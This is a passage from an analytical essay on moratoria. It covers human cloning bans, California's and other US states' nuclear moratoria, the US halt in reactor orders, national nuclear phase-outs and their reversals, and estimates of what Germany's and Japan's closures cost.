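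Demand was low partly because most infertile couples who want a child can try in vitro fertilisation (IVF), use donated eggs or sperm, or adopt. The committee recognised that some people might still prefer cloning, such as gay and lesbian couples who wanted a genetically related child without involving a third party who might later claim parental rights. Rebecca Dresser, a lawyer on the President's Council, thought cloning might be morally acceptable in a few cases, but too few to justify exposing women and children to the trials.

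These causes reinforced one another, and it is hard to separate their effects by studying only one technology. Low demand seems to be the cause that most distinguishes cloning from recombinant DNA research in 1974, which scientists badly wanted to resume. It also explains why the bans have needed so little enforcement.

### Cloned monkeys and the safety argument

Greely had suggested a standard that could reopen the question. He thought researchers should show in other mammals, preferably primates, that cloning was as safe or nearly as safe as normal reproduction or IVF before anyone seriously considered cloning humans. When he wrote this, efforts to clone primates had almost completely failed.

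In January 2018 scientists in Shanghai announced the birth of two cloned long-tailed macaques. They had transferred 79 embryos made with cells from a fetus to 21 surrogate mothers. They also tried cells from an adult monkey, as cloning an adult person would require. They transferred 181 embryos made with these cells to 42 surrogates and got two live births, but both infants soon died.

The same Shanghai group reported in 2024 that a cloned rhesus monkey had lived for more than two years. The team had traced many of the cloning failures to defective placentas, so it gave cloned embryos the placenta-forming cells of ordinary IVF embryos. Of 113 embryos, the team transferred eleven, and one monkey survived.

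Primates can now be cloned, and at least one cause of failure has a partial remedy. The results are still far from meeting Greely's standard, and no government is known to have reopened its ban because of them. Most people say they would oppose cloning even if it were safe, but that moral objection is untested because nobody has yet had to decide whether to keep the ban on a safe procedure.

The prohibitions on reproductive cloning appear to have done little harm so far. The technique is still so dangerous that doctors would have had to refuse it anyway, and the people who lost an option are mainly those who cannot have a genetically related child in any other way. Banning cloning for medical research could have done more harm, but California and Britain kept that research legal. In 2007, scientists also turned ordinary human skin cells into cells that behave much like embryonic stem cells,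 which gave researchers another way to make tissue matched to a patient, without creating an embryo.

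## Conditions that were never met: nuclear construction in the United States

California's moratorium on nuclear power plants, in force since 1976, has no end date, unlike its moratorium on human cloning, which the state replaced on the day it was due to end. The nuclear moratorium lasts until the federal government approves a way to dispose of nuclear waste, which it has never done. Thirteen other states also restricted new plants. In the same decades, utilities across the country stopped ordering reactors, even in states that had no restriction. The state moratoria and the national halt were separate events, though people often treat them as one. A legislature can repeal a state moratorium, but no vote could end the national halt because no law had imposed it.

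### California's condition

A reactor's spent fuel stays dangerously radioactive for thousands of years. The industry had expected to reprocess it to recover the usable uranium and plutonium, so utilities built only small pools for short-term storage. Reprocessing did not develop as planned, and the pools began to fill. In 1976 campaigners put a strict measure, Proposition 15, before California's voters. The legislature passed milder laws as an alternative, to take effect only if voters rejected the proposition, which they did in June.

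The central provision, California Public Resources Code's *Section 25524.2* (2019), prevents the state's Energy Commission from certifying a new nuclear fission plant until three things have happened:

1. The federal government has approved a demonstrated technology or means for the permanent disposal of high-level waste.
2. The commission has found that such a technology exists and has this approval, and has reported its finding to the legislature.
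3. A hundred legislative days have passed without either house voting to reject the finding. If one house does reject it, the commission must look again, and the legislature can then block a second positive finding only by passing a statute.

A companion provision sets a similar condition for reprocessing. The laws exempted two reactors at Diablo Canyon and two at San Onofre. The disposal condition requires an approved method but not a working repository, so it is a little easier to meet than people usually suggest, though California cannot meet it on its own.

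The commission soon found that the condition was unmet. Ryan (1978), in *California Energy Commission Order Denying Petition*, told federal regulators that the commission had refused three utilities' request to reconsider on 22 March 1978. Two utilities, Pacific Gas & Electric and Southern California Edison, sued that year. The trial court's findings indicate that the moratorium was stopping real projects at the time. The court found that the laws had made further spending on nuclear plants "an unreasonable risk", and that the companies would revive their plans if they won.

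The U.S. Supreme Court upheld California's moratorium in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983). Under federal law, only the federal government regulates nuclear safety, while states decide whether they need more power and which kinds of plant make economic sense. The justices said that a state moratorium based on safety would be invalid. California argued that its concern was economic. It said that without a disposal method, spent-fuel pools might fill and force reactors to close, and that nobody could estimate what the waste would eventually cost. The court accepted this argument and declined to investigate the legislators' motives, partly because a state could stop nuclear plants anyway by refusing each one on economic grounds.

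After the ruling, the moratorium could end only if the federal government approved a disposal method or California changed its law. Federal approval looked likely because Congress had just passed the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, and the government was supposed to start taking spent fuel from utilities by 1998. Congress later chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada for a permanent repository, despite the state's fierce opposition. According to the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications (2026), the project then faced technical and legal challenges, poor management, licensing delays and rising costs. In 2010, under a president who had promised to close the project, the Energy Department moved to withdraw the licence application "with prejudice" to stop anyone from reviving it, Power Magazine reported.

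Neither the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) nor California's Energy Commission has found that a demonstrated disposal method exists. One reason for the lack of urgency is that the shutdowns California feared in 1976 did not happen. Utilities packed spent fuel more tightly in their pools and moved older fuel into dry casks, which are sealed steel containers kept at the plant. They still want a repository but can run their reactors without one. California's condition was clearer than most, but it went unmet for fifty years because the federal government, the only one able to meet it, could put off the decision with few immediate consequences.

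### California in 2026

California legislators have tried to change the law since at least 2008, when a repeal bill died in committee. The Washington Examiner's *Nearly 50-year-old law hamstrings nuclear energy in California* reports that later proposals to exempt small modular reactors, which manufacturers would build largely in factories, also failed to reach a vote.

In February 2026 Assemblymember Lisa Calderon introduced AB 2647, which would have exempted reactor designs that the federal government had licensed since 2005. Days before its April hearing, she amended the bill to call for a study instead. Opponents celebrated the change as a defeat of the original plan, according to Davis Vanguard's *Environmental Groups Celebrate Defeat of AB 2647* (2026). They said the country was "hardly any closer" to disposing of spent fuel than in 1976, and that communities near closed plants at San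 Onofre and Humboldt Bay were still living with tons of it. They also said it was a bad time to allow new reactors because the Trump administration was weakening federal safety oversight.

The Assembly gave the study bill final approval by 71 votes to 1, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026. *AB 2647* (GovBuddy, 2026) gives the Energy Commission until 1 January 2028 to assess what new nuclear plants could contribute, and requires it to recommend changes to the two moratorium provisions. State agencies may now include nuclear power in their long-term planning, but the moratorium remains in force, so nobody may build a plant.

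Calderon said that California had made its choice according to "the technologies and needs of that era" (quoted in Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs legislation to accelerate California's fusion industry*, 2026). *Why California Is Reconsidering Its Decision to Shun Nuclear Power* (Penn, 2026) reports that legislators now worry much less about waste than about reaching the state's goal of fully clean electricity by 2045. If they lift the moratorium, it will probably be because they no longer care about the exit condition. But the study may not lead to that, since one commissioned by Hawaii concluded in December 2025 that the state should keep its restriction.

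### The states that repealed

The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), which favours nuclear power, counts fourteen states that have had moratoria. Some banned new plants outright, some required a vote of the legislature or the public, and others, like California, barred them until a federal waste repository existed. Six of the fourteen have repealed their restrictions since 2016.

| State | Year | What changed |
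|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | 2016 | Full repeal, the first by any state |
| Kentucky | 2017 | Full repeal |
| Montana | 2021 | Full repeal |
| West Virginia | 2022 | Full repeal |
| Illinois | 2023–2026 | Governor vetoed a repeal in 2023, then accepted reactors of up to 300 megawatts from 2026; the state lifted the rest at the start of 2026 |
| New Jersey | April 2026 | Disposal requirement replaced by one for safe storage |

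The first four dates come from the U.S. Department of Energy. For Illinois, Morgan Lewis' *US States Continue to Generate Nuclear Legislation* (2025) describes the veto and the compromise, and Bloomberg Government's *NJ Opens Door to Nuclear, as NY Lawmakers Weigh Hitting Pause* reports the final step.

These states acted even though Washington had not solved the waste problem. The alliance attributes the recent repeals to rising demand for electricity, carbon emissions targets, the wish for power that does not depend on the weather, and hopes of attracting a new industry. New Jersey's governor, Mikie Sherrill, mainly wanted lower bills. According to Fox 5 NY's *NJ lifts 50-year block on new nuclear power plants*, energy prices in the state had risen by nearly 78 per cent since 2016, and legislators called the old waste standard "an obsolete and artificial barrier".

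Nuclear News' *New Jersey moves on from de facto nuclear moratorium* (2026) explains that the state's coastal development law had required a federally approved method of waste disposal, a condition nobody could meet. The new law instead requires storage that complies with NRC rules, which existing plants already have. Supporters of repeal see this as a sensible response to decades of safe storage. An opponent could fairly reply that the state gave up on the original problem, since disposal was supposed to replace storage.

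Connecticut and Rhode Island have made smaller changes. Connecticut eased its rules for small modular reactors, and Rhode Island let its utilities buy nuclear power from neighbouring states (Kaufman, 2026, *States Are Lifting Bans On Nuclear Power*). Rhode Island still requires the legislature's approval for a plant of its own. World Nuclear News' *Three US states pave way for new nuclear* lists eight states that still have moratoria: California, Hawaii, Maine, Massachusetts, Minnesota, Oregon, Rhode Island and Vermont. In Oregon, a plant would need both a federal repository and a statewide vote, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Nuclear Moratoriums 101*.

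Opinion has moved in both directions. While New York's governor was raising the state's nuclear target from one gigawatt to five, the chair of the state senate's energy committee was planning a bill for a new two-year moratorium.

Repeal has so far led to little construction. Wisconsin has allowed new reactors for ten years, but no utility has started building one there.

### A halt that no law required

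American utilities ordered about 130 reactors from 1971 to 1974, including 42 in 1973 alone, according to the federal Energy Information Administration. They ordered four in 1975, three in 1976, four in 1977 and two in 1978, and then none for about three decades. They also cancelled almost forty reactors between 1975 and 1978 and about sixty more from 1979 to 1984. They eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered from 1974 to 1978.

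The collapse began more than four years before the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where part of a reactor core melted on 28 March 1979, so the accident cannot have caused it. State moratoria cannot explain the collapse either, since only Rhode Island had one before 1975 and most states never adopted any.

Construction continued for longer than orders did. Work began in 1978 on Shearon Harris in North Carolina, the last reactor started in the 1970s that a utility finished. The NRC next approved construction in February 2012, when it licensed two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. No federal rule had forbidden new plants in the meantime. The NRC stopped issuing full-power operating licences after Three Mile Island, but it resumed in August 1980, about seventeen months later, while the de facto halt continued for three more decades. Some European governments chose to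 close their nuclear plants after public votes. A local referendum in California led to the closure of one troubled plant, Rancho Seco, in 1989, as the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications notes, but nobody made such a decision for the United States as a whole.

### Why the orders stopped

Slower growth in electricity demand fits the timing best. Until 1973 Americans used about 7 per cent more electricity each year, so utilities expected to double their capacity every decade. After the oil shock that autumn, growth fell to about 3 per cent a year for the rest of the 1970s, and utilities had far more plants on order than they needed. They cancelled many coal plants as well as nuclear ones, which suggests that the cause was not specific to nuclear power.

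Borrowing became expensive at about the same time. American banks were charging their best customers 12 per cent by mid-1974 and more than 20 per cent at the peak in 1980 and 1981. High rates hurt nuclear plants more than most investments because a utility borrows for years before it has any electricity to sell. At 10 per cent interest, a dollar borrowed at the start of a six-year project grows to a debt of $1.77 by the end. Over twelve years, which many of the later projects took, it grows to $3.14.

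Critics of government tend to blame regulation, and there is real evidence for this. After the 1979 accident, the NRC ordered changes to control rooms, equipment, training and emergency plans, and builders had to tear out and redo finished work at plants under construction. But costs had already been climbing for years. Komanoff (1981), in *Power Plant Cost Escalation*, found that the real cost of completed reactors rose by 142 per cent between 1971 and 1978, against 68 per cent for coal plants. He attributed most of this increase to stricter standards, which regulators kept adding as the number of reactors grew and operating experience revealed new problems. Regulation therefore probably contributed to the early collapse, but through a gradual tightening that started well before the accident.

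Poor management also raised costs. Many utilities had never run such a large project, and they often began building before the design was complete. In 1985 Forbes called the nuclear programme the largest managerial disaster in business history. One public consortium in Washington State started five reactors, finished one, and in 1983 defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds. The better evidence is that some utilities paid several times as much as others that finished reactors in the same years under the same regulator. If regulation alone had determined costs, they should have paid roughly similar amounts.

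Natural gas was scarce in the 1970s, and in 1978 Congress restricted its use in new power stations, so cheap gas played no part in that decade's collapse in nuclear construction. In 2005 Congress offered loan guarantees and tax credits for new reactors, and within a few years companies had applied to build more than two dozen. Drilling in shale rock then cut the price of gas by more than two-thirds between 2008 and 2012. Most of the applicants gave up, and only four of the reactors went into construction.

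Weak demand and expensive credit seem to be the main reasons utilities stopped ordering reactors. Regulation and bad management then made the remaining plants so costly that few executives wanted another. Cheap natural gas undercut the revival of nuclear construction.

### What the cost studies show

Researchers still disagree about whether reactors have to become more expensive over time. The Congressional Budget Office reported in 2008 that 75 American reactors begun between 1966 and 1977 had cost, on average, about three times their original estimates. If such overruns are inherent in the technology, changing the rules would not reduce them much.

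Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, argued that rising costs are not inherent to nuclear construction. They collected costs for 349 reactors in seven countries. In the United States, costs had roughly tripled even among plants completed before Three Mile Island, and plants completed after it cost from about $1,800 to $11,000 per kilowatt. Costs rose much less in most other countries, and in South Korea, which kept building similar reactors, they fell by about half.

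Koomey, Hultman and Grubler replied in the same journal in 2017, objecting that the study used "overnight" costs, which leave out interest, as if each plant had been built in a single night. For projects that took ten years or more, interest was a large part of what customers paid. They also pointed out that nobody had independently checked the South Korean figures. These are serious criticisms of the totals, but they weaken the comparison between countries less, unless the Korean figures are badly wrong.

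A third study, *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020), broke down American costs by component and found that more than half of the rise from 1976 to 1987 came from "soft" items such as engineering services and the supervision of workers. Later plants of a standard design cost more than the first ones, the opposite of what usually happens in manufacturing. Safety rules explained only part of the growing cost of containment buildings, the thick shells around reactors. However, soft costs can't be cleanly separated from the effects of regulation, because a new rule can also create paperwork, redesign and idle crews. The study weakens the claim that regulation caused the whole increase, but it doesn't show that regulation had little effect.

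### Losing the ability to build

A long enough halt can outlast its causes because the people and firms that did the work have moved on. Manufacturers of nuclear-grade parts need special certification, which they let lapse when there are no orders. Experienced engineers and welders retire without training successors. Designs remain on paper, so nobody discovers which details are hard to build. When a customer does appear, relearning all this makes the first project expensive, which deters the next customer.

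The United States had about 400 nuclear suppliers in the 1980s and 80 by 2008, according to the World Nuclear Association. The builders of the Vogtle reactors had to buy the giant steel reactor vessels from South Korea.

When the NRC licensed two new reactors at Vogtle in 2012, their owners expected to pay about $14 billion and to open them in 2016 and 2017. The designer, Westinghouse, had not finished the detailed engineering. A factory in Louisiana that was supposed to save time by making large sections in advance delivered them late and with defects. Westinghouse went bankrupt in March 2017. The reactors opened in July 2023 and April 2024, about seven years late. Opponents of new plants in California put the cost at $32 billion, and some estimates that include financing are around $35 billion. The owners of a sister project in South Carolina, V.C. Summer, abandoned it unfinished in 2017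 after spending about $9 billion.

Vogtle was one of the first plants of its design, which added to the problems caused by lost capacity. China had been building reactors continuously and still finished its first one of this type more than four years late. But Eash-Gates and colleagues found that workers at recent American plants were up to thirteen times less productive than the industry had assumed, which is hard to attribute to the design alone. Construction of the second Vogtle reactor also went noticeably more smoothly than that of the first, as one would expect if the crews were relearning how to build reactors.

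When the second reactor opened, no American utility had another large reactor under construction, so thousands of trained workers left for other jobs.

This makes nuclear power an imperfect example of what a moratorium does. Utilities lost the ability to build because they stopped building, and a thirty-year legal ban would presumably have had the same effect. A short pause would have done much less harm, because most of the engineers and suppliers would still have been there when it ended.

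### What has changed since 2022

Demand, the weakest part of the industry's case in 1975, has returned. AI data centres need large amounts of power at all hours, and Bloomberg Government's *California Reconsiders Nuclear Amid AI Power Supply Crunch* (2026) names this demand as one of the pressures on California's moratorium. Technology companies have also become direct customers. Microsoft has agreed to buy all the output of Three Mile Island's undamaged reactor, which closed in 2019 and is now called Crane.

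Crane is one of three closed reactors that their owners want to reopen. *Progress Towards Diablo Canyon Extended Operations to 2045* (2026), by the pro-nuclear group Californians for Green Nuclear Power, gives planned restart dates of 2027 for Crane and early 2029 for Duane Arnold in Iowa. It gives no date for Palisades in Michigan, where work was under way.

Congress addressed licensing in the ADVANCE Act, which President Joe Biden signed in July 2024. The act cut the fees that developers of advanced reactors pay for NRC reviews, set a 25-month timetable for some new reactors at existing nuclear sites, and required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that it would not limit nuclear power unnecessarily. President Donald Trump went further with executive orders in 2025, and his administration planned to have new test reactors running by the summer of 2026. The critics in California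 reported that hundreds of NRC staff had left during this overhaul. If so, the NRC may have lost some of the people it needs to meet the shorter deadlines.

These changes address the demand for reactors and the time needed to license them, but they do less to improve the ability to build them. Reopening a closed plant requires operators, inspectors and repair crews, but its reactor vessel and containment building already exist. A utility that orders a new large reactor will still have to find suppliers and train builders, and its investors will have Vogtle's final cost to consider.

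## Nuclear phase-outs decided by vote and later reversed

Voters or legislators in several countries chose to give up nuclear power, whereas no national decision stopped reactor construction in the United States. They usually adopted a phase-out, which closes existing reactors over a number of years, and often banned new ones as well. Most of these countries have since reversed the decision, though few have built new reactors. Germany has not reversed its decision, and it is the standard example of a short pause that became permanent.

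### Germany's three-month suspension

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power to the cooling systems of the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Within four days Chancellor Angela Merkel announced that Germany's seven oldest reactors would close for three months while experts reviewed the safety of all seventeen. An eighth reactor, Krümmel, was already out of service.

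None of the eight German reactors kept offline during the 2011 moratorium ever restarted. On 30 June 2011 the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, voted 513 to 79 for a law that ended their right to operate and gave the other nine reactors closing dates up to the end of 2022. The government later kept the last three running until 15 April 2023 because Russia had cut off most of its gas deliveries to Germany.

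Merkel's decision to phase out nuclear power after the 2011 tsunami returned Germany to a policy it had adopted in 2002. That year, a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens banned new plants and gave each reactor a fixed amount of electricity it could still generate, based on a working life of about 32 years. The last reactor would have closed in about 2022. Two closed early in the phase-out, Stade in 2003 and Obrigheim in 2005. In late 2010, Merkel's coalition gave the older reactors eight more years and the newer ones fourteen, which moved the final closure to the mid-2030s. That extension had been in force for three months when the tsunami struck.

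Germany's 2011 law ended nuclear power more than a decade earlier than the 2010 extension had allowed. The final date was almost the same as under the 2002 law, although the oldest reactors closed somewhat sooner.

In May 2011 Germany's Reactor Safety Commission reported that German plants were better protected against floods and power failures than Fukushima had been, and it did not call for immediate closures, so its review does not explain the decision to restore the phase-out. A separate ethics commission, which Merkel had appointed to consider the risks more broadly, advised leaving nuclear power within ten years. By then her party had lost the state of Baden-Württemberg, which it had governed for 58 years, to a coalition led by the Greens. Nuclear power had been unpopular since the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, and these pressures would probably have brought back the phase-out even if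 every reactor had kept running that spring.

The suspension probably mattered more for the eight oldest reactors. Once they were off, restarting them would have required an unpopular decision, and the country was managing without them. The suspension was also legally weak. In 2013 a court in Hesse ruled that the order closing the Biblis plant had been unlawful, partly because officials had not given its owner, RWE, a proper hearing. The ruling came too late to affect the reactors, since the Bundestag had replaced the suspension with a statute in 2011. The suspension can therefore explain why eight reactors closed in 2011 rather than over the next several years, but not why Germany gave up nuclear power.

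### Six places that turned back

| Place | Decision to stop | Trigger | Reversal | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Referendum in 1980, after which parliament set 2010 as the end date | Three Mile Island | Replacement reactors legal from 2011; limits on number and location removed in 2024 | Six reactors running, new ones planned |
| Italy | Referendums in 1987 and 2011 | Chernobyl, then Fukushima | Law passed in September 2026 | None running, none authorised |
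| Switzerland | Ten-year moratorium on new plants in 1990; ban on new plants approved in 2017 | Chernobyl, then Fukushima | Moratorium expired in 2000; parliament voted to lift the ban in June 2026 | Four running; voters decide on the ban in February 2027 |
| Belgium | Law of January 2003 | Green parties in government | Repeal in May 2025 | Two running, five closed |
| Japan | No ban, but reactors stayed off after routine inspections | Fukushima | Restarts from 2015; pro-nuclear energy plan in 2025 | 15 of 33 restarted |
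| Taiwan | Government policy of 2016, soon made law | Fukushima and a change of government | Referendum in 2018, new licensing law in 2025, referendum in 2026 | None running; one plant may restart in 2028 |

All three options in Sweden's 1980 referendum would have phased out nuclear power. Parliament then set a deadline of 2010 but let companies finish the reactors they were building, so the number in operation rose to twelve. The government forced two to close, in 1999 and 2005. In 2010 the other ten were still running, and parliament voted 174 to 172 to let owners replace them. The owners shut four more between 2015 and 2020, mainly because electricity was cheap and the tax on reactors was high.

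In 1987 Italians voted on who could choose sites for nuclear plants, on payments to host communities and on the state utility's nuclear projects abroad. None of the questions proposed a ban, but the government took the result as a rejection of nuclear power, declared a five-year moratorium on new plants, and closed the country's last two reactors in 1990. Building did not resume after the five years ended. A later government legislated for new plants in 2009, but 94 per cent of voters rejected the plan in June 2011, three months after the Fukushima accident.

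The Swiss moratorium of 1990 is one of the few that expired. Voters refused to renew it in 2003, although two years later they approved the moratorium on genetically modified crops that Switzerland still has. The utilities did not apply to build new reactors until 2008, and the government suspended the applications after Fukushima. In 2017, 58.2 per cent of voters accepted a ban on new plants, according to news.at's *Schweizer Parlament hebt AKW-Neubauverbot auf*. Existing plants could run for as long as the regulator considered them safe.

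Belgium passed its phase-out law in 2003 after Green parties joined the governing coalition, not in response to an accident. The Greens obtained a schedule that closed each reactor after forty years, but later governments postponed several of the dates. According to World Nuclear News' *Belgian nuclear power plant negotiations extended* (2026), parliament repealed the phase-out by a large majority in May 2025, but two more reactors still closed before the end of the year. Their operator had long planned for closure, and the repeal did not oblige it to change its plans.

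Japan never passed a ban, but its reactors have to stop regularly for inspection, and after Fukushima local and national authorities did not let them restart. None was running from September 2013 to August 2015. To restart a reactor, its owner had to satisfy a new regulator with stricter rules and then, in practice, get the consent of the prefecture's governor. The conditions were clear and some plants met them, but slowly. A reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa restarted in January 2026 after 13 years and 10 months, according to The Japan News' *Restarted Reactor Key Milestone in Japan Energy Policy* (2026).

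Taiwan completed its nuclear phase-out even though voters removed the 2025 deadline from the Electricity Act in November 2018. Two months after the vote, the economics minister said there would be no extensions or restarts, and the government let each reactor's forty-year licence run out. The last reactor, at the Maanshan plant, closed in May 2025. Focus Taiwan's *Pingtung seeks full safeguards before Maanshan nuclear plant restart* (2026) reports that a proposal to restart the plant won 74.2 per cent of the vote in a referendum that August but failed because too few people took part. A broader question passed on 28 November 2026 with about 62 per cent in favour, according to the preliminary result in World Nuclear News' *Taiwan votes in favour of return to nuclear energy* (2026). The result gives the government a mandate to reconsider its policy but does not restart any reactors.

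Matthew Barnett's two types leave little room for these cases. Sweden's deadline lasted thirty years and Belgium's law twenty-two, and legislators then undid both.

### China's approval freeze

China also suspended approvals for new nuclear plants after Fukushima, but only for nineteen months. On 16 March 2011 the State Council, China's cabinet, halted approvals until the government had a safety plan, and ordered inspections of every reactor in operation or under construction. The inspections took about nine months. The cabinet adopted the safety plan and resumed approvals on 24 October 2012.

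Under the new, tighter terms, new reactors had to meet the latest safety standards, and until 2015 the government would approve only a small number, all on the coast. The restriction on inland plants lasted much longer than planned, and by 2025 the government still had not approved one.

China could resume its nuclear programme more easily than Germany for several reasons. The freeze covered only approvals, so builders kept working on more than two dozen reactors already under construction. Electricity demand was growing quickly. The cabinet that declared the freeze could also end it without an election or a referendum, but this gave the public little say, so the speed of the Chinese approach is not purely an advantage.

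### What reversed the decisions

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 had the clearest effect on these reversals. Belgium had planned to close its last two reactors, Doel 4 and Tihange 3, in 2025. After the invasion, it agreed with their owner, Engie, to keep them running for ten more years, and took on the liability for nuclear waste in return for €15 billion. The Italian government also cites the war, along with rising demand and climate targets, as a reason to return to nuclear energy (Los Angeles Times, *40 years after Chernobyl, Italy greenlights a return to nuclear energy*, 2026).

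Sweden first reversed its phase-out twelve years before the invasion, so the invasion can't be the whole explanation. Climate policy was more important there. A country that wants to stop burning fossil fuels needs more electricity for cars and heating, and closing reactors makes the target harder to reach. Swissinfo's *Switzerland edges toward lifting ban on new nuclear plants* describes how the age of the reactors added to this pressure in Switzerland, where the remaining four supply about 30 per cent of the country's power and will probably close in the coming years. A ban on replacing a plant causes no problems until the plant nears the end of its life, decades later, and the politicians who then have to deal with them often had no part in the ban.

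Fears about fuel supply have been strongest in Taiwan. A legislator citing an American war game told the economics minister that a Chinese blockade would exhaust the island's natural gas in ten days, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan could re-start No. 3 nuclear plant in 2028* (2026). Gas produced nearly half of Taiwan's electricity in 2025. War in the Middle East then raised prices, and by the end of August 2026 the state utility had paid over NT$70 billion (about $2.15 billion) more for gas than it would have at prewar prices. *Taiwan industry seeks nuclear restart and utility relief amid energy costs boom* (Liu, 2026) reports that business groups were pressing for faster restarts. The governments of Japan and Taiwan also want power for AI data centres and chip factories.

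In Sweden, Italy and Belgium, new governments responded to these pressures by changing the law. In Japan, the party that won the December 2012 election dropped its predecessor's aim of ending nuclear power in the 2030s. In Taiwan, by contrast, the party that carried out the phase-out still holds the presidency. The opposition, which controls the legislature, forced a decision on restarts, but President Lai Ching-te had already moved towards them.

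German politicians faced the same war and climate targets, but they extended the life of the three remaining reactors by three and a half months. The reactors were near the end of their fuel, and their owners had spent a decade preparing to close them. The Greens, who were in government, opposed a longer extension. By the time Friedrich Merz, who was more sympathetic to nuclear power, became chancellor in May 2025, dismantling was well advanced. Workers blew up the cooling towers at Gundremmingen that October. Sweden's long deadline had left reactors that a later parliament could save, but Germany closed its last ones before opinion turned.

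### Repeal on paper and reactors built

None of the three European countries that have passed repeals has started building a reactor. Sweden, which has come furthest, allowed replacement reactors from 2011, but nobody began one for more than a decade, and companies acted only when the state offered money. World Nuclear News' *Swedish state taking majority stake in Videberg Kraft* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the government agreed to take 60 per cent of Videberg Kraft, which plans three small reactors near the Ringhals plant. According to POWER's *Blykalla, Studsvik File for Up to 1.7 GW of New Swedish Nuclear*, the government had asked for authority to inject up to SEK 34.3 billion (about $3.7 billion) during construction and had offered to bear part of the fixed cost of a new waste system.

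The European Commission must still approve the aid. The Swedish government expects approval in late 2027 and the first reactors in the mid-2030s, according to Demokraatti's *Ruotsi päätti tukea uutta ydinenergiahanketta* (2026), a Finnish report that mentions estimates of about €40 billion for the project. The coalition that took office in December 2026 says the expansion will continue, but it lacks a majority of its own, according to Miljö & Utveckling's *Ny regering, ny klimatpolitik*.

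Italy's new law gives the government twelve months to write rules on licensing, safety and waste, but does not authorise any reactors. The country still has no permanent storage site for the waste from its first four reactors.

*Switzerland Can Build Nuclear Power Plants Again* (Michel, 2026) found no Swiss utility willing to commit to building a plant. Axpo, the most obvious candidate, said a single company could bear the financial risk only if the state assumed most of it. A new plant is unlikely to open before 2045. The ban on new plants is also still in force. On 28 February 2027, voters will decide whether to lift it, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss to vote on nuclear power, foie gras and naturalisation*.

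Restarting a closed plant is quicker than building one, but only if it has not been dismantled. Belgium halted all dismantling in April 2026 when it opened talks with Engie on buying the seven reactors. The two sides disagree about the price and have missed two deadlines, and their next target is 12 December. Even if they agree, only two reactors, perhaps three, may be fit for longer operation, according to The Brussels Times' *Belgian government and Engie miss second deadline for nuclear reactor takeover deal*. Taiwan's state utility has ruled out restarting its oldest plant because the equipment has aged too badly, and it hopes to restart Maanshan in 2028 at the earliest.

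Japan is the only one of the six to have restarted many reactors, and a lack of trust has slowed restarts there as much as engineering has. To win over Niigata, the prefecture that hosts the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, the national government promised to pay for evacuation routes and the plant's owner, TEPCO, offered ¥100 billion for local businesses, according to *Japan’s Nuclear Power Plants in 2025*. Another utility, Chūbu Electric, turned out to have falsified earthquake data for its Hamaoka plant. It withdrew its restart application in September 2026, according to *Japan’s Nuclear Power Plants in 2026*.

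### What closure cost

The most careful estimate of the cost of Germany's phase-out comes from the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha. They used hourly data on German power plants from 2010 to 2017 and a machine-learning model to predict how each plant would have run if the closed reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost electricity. In a 2019 working paper, *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, they put the cost at about $12 billion a year, more than 70 per cent of it from roughly 1,100 additional deaths a year from air pollution. In the 2022 journal version, they gave a range of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, with deaths still the largest part.

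The cost estimate depends heavily on the value assigned to a life. The 2019 figures imply more than $7.5 million per death. Air pollution kills mostly old people, so counting lost years of life instead would give a smaller total. The estimate also depends on the baseline. Under the 2002 law, most of the reactors that closed in 2011 would have shut by the middle of the decade anyway, so much of the cost is attributable to the long-standing phase-out rather than the suspension.

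Pushker Kharecha and Makiko Sato, climate scientists at Columbia University, reached a higher number in 2019 by estimating how many deaths Germany and Japan could have prevented if they had cut coal instead of nuclear power. They multiplied the electricity involved by standard death rates for each fuel and arrived at 28,000 deaths for the two countries together between 2011 and 2017. The estimate assumes that both governments could have closed coal plants as readily as reactors, which is doubtful for Japan, where the reactors stopped within fourteen months.

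Japan also had deaths from higher electricity prices. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi compared regions where prices rose by different amounts after the shutdowns. People used less heating where power cost more, and the economists attributed at least 1,280 deaths in 21 large cities from 2011 to 2014 to the higher prices. They concluded that the shutdown had killed more people than the accident, but that depends on whether the accident's toll includes deaths from the aftermath. Authorities in Fukushima Prefecture have linked more than 2,300 deaths to the disaster's aftermath, mostly from the strain of evacuation.

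In 2021 the German government agreed to pay four utilities about €2.4 billion for lost production and for investments they had made because of the 2010 extension. This was a transfer from taxpayers to companies, so it should not be added to the other estimates.

### Accident risk, waste and renewables

Defenders of the phase-out reply that such estimates leave out a catastrophe, but Jarvis and his colleagues considered accidents and thought the risk far too small to change their result. A rough calculation supports their view. The world's reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, with two disasters on the scale of Chernobyl or Fukushima. At that rate, ten reactors would have one such disaster every thousand years on average. The Japanese government puts the cost of Fukushima at about €150 billion, so the expected cost for ten reactors is about €0.15 billion a year. An accident would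 have to be at least twenty times as likely, or twenty times as expensive, to match even the low end of the German range.

Some estimates are that much higher. In 2011 the consultancy Versicherungsforen Leipzig, working for Germany's renewable energy association, put the damage from a worst-case accident at about €6 trillion, since a meltdown in a densely populated country could displace millions of people. At the same frequency, that would justify the closures. But most accidents would be less severe, and neither of the two disasters so far cost nearly as much. Voters may still reasonably pay extra to avoid a small chance of a very large loss.

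Waste is a weaker argument for closing reactors early. Germany already had decades of spent fuel and needed a permanent store whether its plants ran for 32 years or 45. Running them longer adds to the volume of waste, but the hard part is still finding a site that people will accept.

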